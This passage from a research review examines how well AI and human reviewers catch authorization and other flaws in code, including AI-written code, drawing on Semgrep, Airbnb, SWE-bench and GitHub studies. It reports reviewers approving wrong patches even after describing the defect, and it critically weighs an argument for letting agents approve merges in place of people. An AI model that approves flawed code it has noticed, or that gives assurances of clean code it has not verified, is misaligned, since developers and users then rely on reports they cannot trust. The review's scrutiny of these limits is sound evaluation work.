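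Semgrep examined the code at the missed locations and attributes about half of the misses to authorization code that was spread across the path of the request. In the rest, the models had found a flaw where users download files but missed the same flaw where users open documents, prompts and tools. Semgrep thinks the models learned the textbook example, usually a file download, rather than the general idea. But Semgrep does not report which files the models had opened, so they may instead have missed these flaws because they did not search all the relevant code.

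The test covers one application. Semgrep chose it because it was the hardest of its four, and recall was higher on the others. With only 27 flaws, the estimate of how many misses the models share is rough. Semgrep also sells a competing product, but that product found only two of the 19 flaws that all the models missed.

A different way of searching can find flaws that a strong model misses. Semgrep's product combines a model with fixed rules that trace a value from the request to the database. On four repositories, it found 63 IDORs that Claude Security with Mythos had missed, and Semgrep confirmed all of them by hand. The product found 40 of the 63 in all three runs, so luck explains little of the difference. Semgrep reported only the flaws that its product found and Mythos missed, not the reverse, so the comparison can't show how many flaws both missed.

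The software around a model can also matter a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall on Semgrep's IDOR benchmark varied by a factor of 6.5 across three software set-ups. A different reviewing model that uses the same search method may therefore still miss many of the flaws that the author model missed.

To measure shared misses between authors and reviewers, researchers would need at least two models in both roles. Each model would write applications from a policy that the researchers hold, and the researchers would test every endpoint with several accounts to find the flaws. Both models would then review all the code. The results might look like this:

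| Reviewer | Misses among flaws that model A wrote | Misses among flaws that model B wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 40% |
| Model B | 40% | 60% |

In this invented example, the two reviewers are equally good overall, but each misses more of its own flaws than of the other's. If model A missed 60% in both columns and model B missed 40% in both, model B would simply be the better reviewer. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart with only one AI author, as in Song's test.

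### Similar training and missing policies

An AI author and an AI reviewer can miss the same flaw because they learned the same mistake in training, or because neither has access to the rule that the code breaks. A reviewer model with different training may fix the first problem, but it cannot fix the second if the rule is one business's private policy.

Zietsman (2026) ran three small experiments that show both problems, though none involved authorization. Each used five Python functions with one planted bug per function, and each reviewer saw every function five times.

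The first experiment used familiar bugs, such as a leap-year rule that ignores centuries, and Claude found all of them every time. The second used bugs that break a convention of some trade. Claude found three of these in all five runs and another in four. It never found the fifth, a method of calculating interest rates that is generally reasonable but wrong by bond-market convention. Each time, Claude raised an unrelated concern about sorted data and declared the calculation correct.

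The third experiment used four reviewers and five more conventions. The table shows in how many of the five runs each reviewer found the bug.

| Convention that the code breaks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the day in the gas trade | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Codes allowed as a patient's main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
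| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the reserve fuel case, the code had swapped the required times for jet and piston aircraft. In all five runs, Claude missed the swap and stated the wrong times as the official rule. Gemini found the bug every time. A team that used Claude as both author and reviewer might never have discovered it, but would have with Gemini as the reviewer.

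Changing the reviewer did not help with the diagnosis codes, because none of the four reviewers applied the rule. That rule is public, so a future model could learn it, unlike a company's unpublished rule about who may read its invoices. Zietsman points out that a public experiment cannot really test an unpublished rule.

The experiments are too small to give reliable rates. The bugs were planted to test the idea, and two of the four reviewers in the last experiment ran on Claude models. Small clues also had large effects. Amazon Q found the gas-trade bug in all five runs, but in only two after Zietsman removed an unused line of code that hinted at it.

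Missing policies limit what extra reviewers can achieve. Suppose an application could have 100 flaws, 20 of which break a rule that nobody could guess. Without the rule, the author and every reviewer miss all 20. Each misses a quarter of the remaining 80, independently of the others. Assume too that anyone who has the policy misses only a quarter of the 20.

| Set-up | Flaws that get through |
|---|---|
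| Author and one reviewer, without the policy | 25 |
| Author and two reviewers, without the policy | 21 |
| Author without the policy, one reviewer with it | 10 |
| Author and one reviewer, both with the policy | 6 |

In the first row, the author and the reviewer each miss 40 flaws, including 25 of the same ones, which gives an r of 0.375. The example doesn't assume that the two had similar training, so the whole correlation comes from the missing rule. Adding a second reviewer catches only four of the 25 shared misses, while giving one reviewer the policy catches 15. Even a hundred reviewers without the policy would still miss at least 20.

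The numbers are invented, and the share of flaws that depend on a rule models can't guess may be much smaller than a fifth. The audits of AI-written code showed that models can often guess that invoices are private.

### Reviewing against a written specification

Zietsman's second experiment also produced some accidental evidence that written rules help. In the original version, a comment at the top of each function stated the convention, so Claude could find a bug by comparing the code with the comment. These comments were in effect specifications, so Zietsman replaced them with neutral ones.

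Zietsman instead recommends a specification that a computer can run. A person writes down a situation and the required result, and a program checks the code against it. For the accounting application, one test would log in as one customer, request another customer's invoice and pass only if the application refused, regardless of what any model has learned about invoices.

Tests of this kind caught all 15 of Zietsman's planted bugs, but they targeted those exact bugs. In a real project, somebody has to write the tests without knowing where the flaws are.

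Studies that gave reviewers a specification in plain language have had mixed results. Zietsman describes an industrial trial of SGCR, a system that reviewed code against human-written rules. Developers adopted its suggestions 90.9% more often than those of an ordinary AI reviewer. This figure reflects how useful developers found the suggestions, not how many flaws the system caught. Zietsman also cites two studies by Jin and Chen, in which models compared code with written requirements and often rejected code that met them. Asking the models for more elaborate reasoning made this worse.

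Song's experiment offers a further reason for caution. GPT-5.4's F1 was 32.3% with the original request and 32.1% without it, and both Gemini models scored slightly higher without it. This is weak evidence about policies, however, because the request only described what to produce and may not have contained the information a reviewer needed to find the planted errors.

None of these studies compared how many authorization flaws a reviewer found with and without a written access policy. The case for providing one rests on the logic of the invoice example and on small experiments in other fields.

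A written policy also helps only if it comes from someone who knows the real one. If a model derives the policy from code that another model wrote, it may describe the flaw as intended behaviour. Zietsman cites a study that found this kind of problem in model-written tests, which concentrated on the errors that models tend to make and neglected the more varied errors of people. If the written policy itself is wrong, the author and the reviewer will both follow it, and the reviewer will approve the mistake.

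## AI review on production code and real patches

Public benchmarks rarely contain the private rules that a company's reviewers have to apply. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), who both work at Airbnb, tested AI reviewers on flaws that the company had confirmed and fixed. The flaws were reported by outside researchers, whom Airbnb rewards for reports, by security firms it hires to test its systems, and by its own engineers.

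Authorization flaws were heavily over-represented in these records, so the researchers sampled separately from authorization flaws and all other flaws. However, they did not report results for each group. The study therefore shows how AI reviewers perform on one company's own flaws, many of them in authorization, but not whether authorization flaws are harder for them than other flaws.

### Two tests on Airbnb's flaws

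The first test imitates everyday code review. The agent received a pull request that had introduced a flaw, with access to the rest of the repository, and had to report any security problems the edits created. To find these pull requests, the researchers had a language model propose which change had caused each fixed flaw, and one researcher checked the proposals. They excluded flaws that arose from several pull requests together, for example when one added the faulty code and another enabled it, which left 40 cases.

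The second test had 49 cases. In each, the agent received the repository as it stood just before the fix and had to search it for flaws.

The researchers did not tell the agent which flaw to look for, or whether there was one. It had up to 60 turns to read files, list folders and search for files by name. GPT-5.5 then compared the agent's reports with a description of the known flaw and judged whether acting on the reports would have largely removed the flaw. The table shows how many flaws each model found before and after the researchers tried to improve the instructions.

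| Model | Pull requests, before | Pull requests, after | Repositories, before | Repositories, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 30 of 49 | 33 of 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 of 40 | 12 of 40 | 35 of 49 | 34 of 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 of 40 | 7 of 40 | 18 of 49 | 22 of 49 |

With the revised instructions, GPT-5.5 had the best result on pull requests (57%) and Sonnet 4.6 had the best result on repositories (69%). The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 42% to 72% for GPT-5.5 and 56% to 81% for Sonnet 4.6. After allowing for the number of comparisons they made, the researchers found only one clear difference between models, between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on pull requests, so Sonnet's lead on repositories could be due to chance.

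GPT-5.5 read descriptions of the flaws and the records of the missed cases, then suggested changes to the instructions. The researchers did this once and retested the models on the same cases, which should have favoured the new instructions. Even so, no model clearly improved, and Sonnet found one fewer flaw in each test.

Several features of the study make its rates uncertain. Each figure comes from a single run, and nobody checked GPT-5.5's verdicts against human ones on a large scale, although it judged its own reports as well as those of the Claude models. In the repository test, the agent also started from a fixed list of files, which the paper at one point calls "modified files" without specifying which change had modified them. If they were the files that the later fix changed, the list removed much of the search that the undirected agent failed at on BAC-BENCH.

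Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri measured only recall and did not count false alarms.

### Why the models missed flaws at Airbnb

Opus 4.7 often read very little when reviewing pull requests. In 12 of the 40 cases, it opened no files and reported nothing. Most of these were small edits, such as a changed parameter or a new setting that turns on a feature. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri write that authorization flaws most often slip in through edits like these, but they give no figures.

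Sonnet 4.6 used its tools about 25 times per pull request, more than twice as often as GPT-5.5, but found fewer flaws. In some cases it noticed suspicious code, saw a similar authorization check on a neighbouring function, and stopped without verifying that the check covered the suspicious code. In another case, both models examined a function that let callers bypass authorization. Sonnet described it as an unusual way to write the code, while GPT-5.5 concluded that anyone could use it to perform a privileged operation on behalf of any user without logging in.

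The instructions may have caused some of the misses. For pull requests, they told the agent that missing a theoretical problem was better than reporting noise. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet reported nothing in 74% of the pull requests where they missed the flaw, and Opus in 90%. The models may have suspected some of these flaws but been unable to confirm them. The repository instructions instead told the agent to verify that every entry point had a working access check, and included examples of flaws common at Airbnb. In that test, all three models used their tools at least about twice as much and found a larger share of the flaws.

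Sonnet's misses in the repository test were also less complete. In all nine that the researchers analysed, it reported other findings, five on average. In one case, it reported missing authorization checks on five related endpoints but missed the known flaw, an endpoint that disclosed private messages, so fixing all five would still have left the messages exposed. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri think such reports could well be real flaws, although they did not confirm them.

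The models also missed pattern flaws. In three cases GPT-5.5 read a file that used a well-known unsafe method of loading data and reported nothing, while Sonnet reliably recognized the same method. All three models consistently missed flaws in outside libraries, flaws that let users exhaust the system's resources, and flaws where user input passed through many services. They also missed responses that included fields meant only for internal use. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri say nobody could infer from the code alone which fields those were, so this failure, at least, came from a missing policy.

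### Wrong patches that AI reviewers accepted

The Airbnb study does not identify who or what wrote the flawed code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tests AI reviewers on AI-written patches. The patches came from public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in open-source Python projects. Some incorrect patches pass the benchmark's tests but fail a stronger set called SWE-ABS.

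The researchers selected 90 patches for Django, a web framework. After rechecking the labels, they classed 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The models had the original problem report and the code, and could write and run their own tests, but could not see the stronger tests.

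| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 of 55 | 26 of 55 | 25 of 55 (45%) | 2 of 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36 of 55 | 33 of 55 | 27 of 55 (49%) | 3 of 35 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43 of 55 | 35 of 55 | 28 of 55 (51%) | 4 of 35 |

Higher effort settings helped every model, but even at the highest setting tested, the models accepted about half of the wrong patches. They rarely rejected correct ones.

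These were functional defects, not security flaws. The reviewers had instructions to reject a patch only if it failed to meet a requirement or had a functional defect that mattered. The results therefore apply to authorization only indirectly, by showing how much a current model can miss when it approves a patch.

The stronger tests may also make the reviewers look worse than they were, because the tests derive from each project's official fix, which may do more than the problem report asked for. The researchers later had Claude Opus 5.5, one of the three reviewing models, compare the tests with the reports. It judged that 32 of the 55 wrong patches failed a test of something the report did not require. At high effort, the reviewers accepted 8, 9 and 11 of the other 23, or 35% to 48%. Opus found only six patches that clearly broke a stated requirement, and each reviewer at high effort accepted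 one or two of those.

In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer described the defect that made the patch wrong, but decided either that the defect did not matter or that nobody had asked for the missing behaviour. A reviewer could likewise notice that the invoice endpoint lets any customer read any invoice, and approve the code because no requirement says that invoices are private.

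Shen and colleagues also calculated how much an approval lowers the chance that a patch is wrong. By their count, about 17% of the Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests fail the stronger tests. If a team merged only the patches that Opus 5.5 accepted at high effort, that share would fall to about 9%. If half of the incoming patches were wrong, about a third of the approved ones would still be wrong.

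A second Claude model would have caught some of the remaining patches. Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort accepted the same 21 of the 55 wrong patches, compared with about 13 expected if their errors were independent. Familiarity with the project did not seem to help. Opus could often reproduce the official fix from the problem report alone, probably because it had seen the fix in training. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches when it could reproduce the whole fix and 31% when it could reproduce only part of it. The problems whose whole fix it could reproduce may have been harder to review.

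The lead author works for Trust My Bot, whose software runs this kind of AI review on code changes, so the poor results go against the company's commercial interest.

### How many flaws human reviewers catch

Human reviewers miss many flaws too. In *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), 150 participants, most of them software engineers, reviewed a 160-line change to a sign-up system. The change contained two flaws: an error log that could record a user's password, and an outdated method of protecting stored passwords.

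| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review (33 people) | 3% | 21% |
| Review for security (117 people) | 46% | 62% |

Some of the people in the second row also had a checklist of security questions, but it made no significant difference, even when the researchers tailored it to the flaws in the code. Being told to think about security helped far more. Among those who weren't told this, the only person who noticed the log worked at a bank that warns its staff about this mistake.

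Neither flaw involved authorization, but an earlier experiment comes a little closer. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 participants one of two versions of a program that manages employees' holidays. One version had an SQL injection flaw, and the other accepted negative numbers, which could give users a benefit they should not have. Participants found the SQL injection much more easily, which the researchers attribute to its familiar, textbook form of attack. To find the other flaw, a reviewer had to think about what the application should allow. People may therefore share the weakness that researchers have been testing for in models, although a rule against negative holidays is easier to guess than most access policies.

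After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code had a vulnerability and let them look again. Sixty of the 146 never found it. In a 2013 experiment, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known flaws, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate.

*Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023) examined human reviews in two large open-source communities, OpenStack and Qt, and found that fewer than 1% of comments concerned security. Of the 539 security comments it analysed, 31 were about improper access. These counts do not measure recall, because nobody knows how many flaws the reviewers overlooked.

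Early AI reviewers behaved similarly. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) tested GitHub Copilot's review feature on code with known flaws. The feature frequently missed SQL injection, cross-site scripting and unsafe handling of incoming data, and commented mainly on style and spelling. The test is more than a year old, so it is weak evidence of how the current product performs.

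The 46% and 62% for people reviewing for security are not directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 57% at Airbnb, because the flaws, the code and the tasks were all different. None of these studies gave human and AI reviewers the same authorization flaws. Still, the human figures show that an AI reviewer that misses half of the flaws is not necessarily worse than a person.

### Authorization flaws that AI tools found in real software

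Tools that miss many flaws can still find important ones. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a tool called BOLABuster to look for broken object-level authorization. Unit 42 reports that it found flaws in three widely used open-source programs:

- In Grafana, which displays data in charts, users from outside an organization could delete some of its saved dashboards.
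- In Harbor, which stores software packages, project maintainers could change settings that the official documentation reserves for administrators.
- In Easy!Appointments, a scheduling program, 15 endpoints let users with few privileges get around authorization.

BOLABuster tests a running application rather than reviewing its code. A language model reads the description of the application's API, identifies the endpoints that handle private objects, and writes tests in which one user tries to act on another user's object. The tool runs these tests on a working copy of the application. The model then interprets the responses, and people verify any suspected flaws. This automates much of the laborious preparation for testing with two accounts. This verification still depends on a policy, which Harbor's developers had written down.

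The security company ZeroPath uses models to read code. Its *Authorization Bugs Are Having Their SQL Injection Moment* (2025) lists flaws that the company found with AI help and describes as confirmed, including eight authorization flaws in RAGFlow, a program for searching documents. Authorization flaws made up 53% of the critical flaws it reported. ZeroPath sells a product for finding flaws, and it gives no rate for false alarms or misses. It also cites OWASP as saying that 94% of applications have broken access control, whereas OWASP's current average is 3.73%, so its general statistics need more caution than its individual findings.

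Better records exist of the errors made in finding FLINT's confirmed flaws and the real, previously unknown IDORs in Semgrep's 2025 test. The agents in that test raised about six false alarms for every real flaw.

Developers of frontier models have also announced discoveries. Google's Big Sleep team reported in 2024 that its agent had found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in widely used software, which Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri cite as evidence that agents can do what fixed rules cannot. Anthropic has published flaws that its Mythos model found, some of which Vidoc Security reproduced with public models. Announcements like these show that a model can find serious flaws that people had overlooked, but they do not usually include how many flaws the model missed in the same code.

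### Finding one flaw and finding them all

Suppose an application has ten authorization flaws, and a reviewer has the same independent chance of finding each one. The table shows the chance that it finds at least one and the chance that it finds all ten. Finding one is enough for an impressive announcement, but a team needs the reviewer to find all ten before it can call the application free of such flaws.

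| Chance of finding each flaw | Finds at least one | Finds all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 1 in 10 million |
| 69% | More than 99.9% | 2% |
| 95% | More than 99.9% | 60% |

The middle row uses Sonnet's recall on Airbnb's repositories. A reviewer with that recall would almost always find at least one of the ten flaws and miss at least one. In practice, a reviewer tends to find or miss flaws with the same cause together. This would raise both the chance of finding all ten and the chance of missing all ten and reporting the code clean.

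A list of flaws an AI reviewer has found therefore cannot justify treating a review that reports no flaws as approval, though it can justify running the reviewer, because each confirmed flaw is useful even if others remain. Attackers can also benefit from a model with low recall, because they may need only one flaw, while developers have to find them all.

### AI reviews of AI-written pull requests

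AI review of AI-written code is already common enough to study at scale. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) searched public GitHub activity from January 2024 to mid-April 2026. They identified AI authors and reviewers by the accounts these tools use or the text they add to their work. Of about 2.8 million pull requests with an identifiable AI author, 248,641 (8.8%) received at least one AI review.

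They found fewer than 100 such pull requests in the first quarter of 2025 and more than 80,000 in the third. In most cases the same product had written and reviewed the code, though the share varied widely by product.

| Product that wrote the code | Reviewed by the same product | Reviewed by another product |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 166,442 | 7,515 |
| OpenAI Codex | 37,247 | 31,601 |
| Devin | 3,811 | 1,171 |
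| Cursor | 0 | 2,309 |
| Claude Code | 10 | 2,042 |

The table cannot show how often a model reviewed its own work, because it lists products, and two products may run the same model or one product may offer several. It also does not show how often AI was the only reviewer, because the researchers looked only for AI reviews and a person may also have read the code.

The data contain no list of real defects, so they cannot show whether any review was correct. Three of the four products that the researchers could compare left 58% to 65% more comments, on average, on code from the same product than on code from others. This is weak evidence against lenient self-review because most of the difference came from a small number of pull requests with many comments, and the researchers did not match the two groups by size or type of change. The first AI review typically arrived within minutes, which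 is convenient but does not indicate its quality.

An AI reviewer's approval may also count toward the number of approvals that many projects require before anyone can merge a pull request, while a comment does not. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb do not report how many AI reviews were approvals, or whether any satisfied such a requirement.

A team can give an AI reviewer formal power in two ways. The team can let the AI block a change but still require a person's approval. The AI's misses then leave the team no worse off, unless people read less carefully because of it. Or the team can accept the AI's approval instead of a person's, and any flaw it misses may then go straight into the application.

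### The case for replacing human review

Monperrus (2026) argues for the second arrangement in *The End of Code Review*. He wants platforms such as GitHub to extend their permissions to let an agent approve a change, request corrections or block a merge, as a person can. He thinks the agent's approval should be enough for most changes.

He argues that agents can do everything teams expect from code review, including finding defects, enforcing style and explaining changes to colleagues. He also argues that people cannot keep up with the amount of code agents write, so they approve whatever looks plausible and passes its tests. Finally, he argues that human review takes too much time, 10% to 15% of developers' working hours at large organizations, while the number of defects that only a person would catch is shrinking.

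The second point is the strongest. Experiments by Braz and her colleagues support it, since most people who received no security instructions missed flaws in a change of only 160 lines. A required human approval may protect much less than it appears to.

But weak human review does not show that AI review is good enough to replace it. Monperrus presents no new data, and much of his evidence is agents' success on SWE-bench. Shen and colleagues report that stronger tests reject 18.6% of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified. Monperrus also describes agents' reviews as deterministic, meaning the same code always gets the same review, but the repeated runs by Tal and colleagues and by Semgrep produced different findings.

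The Airbnb results support adding an AI reviewer more than they support removing human reviewers. All 40 pull requests had passed whatever checks Airbnb used at the time, so those checks had missed every flaw that GPT-5.5 caught. But the sample contains no flaws that Airbnb's reviewers caught before merging, so it cannot show how many of those an AI reviewer working alone would have missed.

Monperrus accepts the objections that an agent may approve a defect without signalling doubt, and that models from the same family may share blind spots when one writes code and another reviews it. He proposes requiring agreement between several independent agents, training reviewers to admit uncertainty, and using specialized models for security. Requiring agreement works less well when reviewers' errors overlap, as they did in Song's experiment and in Semgrep's test of five models.

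He would also have people decide on high-risk changes, new designs, security-critical code in regulated industries, and any change that an agent cannot judge because it has never seen the relevant requirements. The last category could include a lot of authorization code. The change to the invoice endpoint falls into it if nobody has told the agent whether employees may read every invoice. Someone would have to recognize that before the agent approved the change, but little in a one-line edit to a database query shows that it depends on an unwritten rule.
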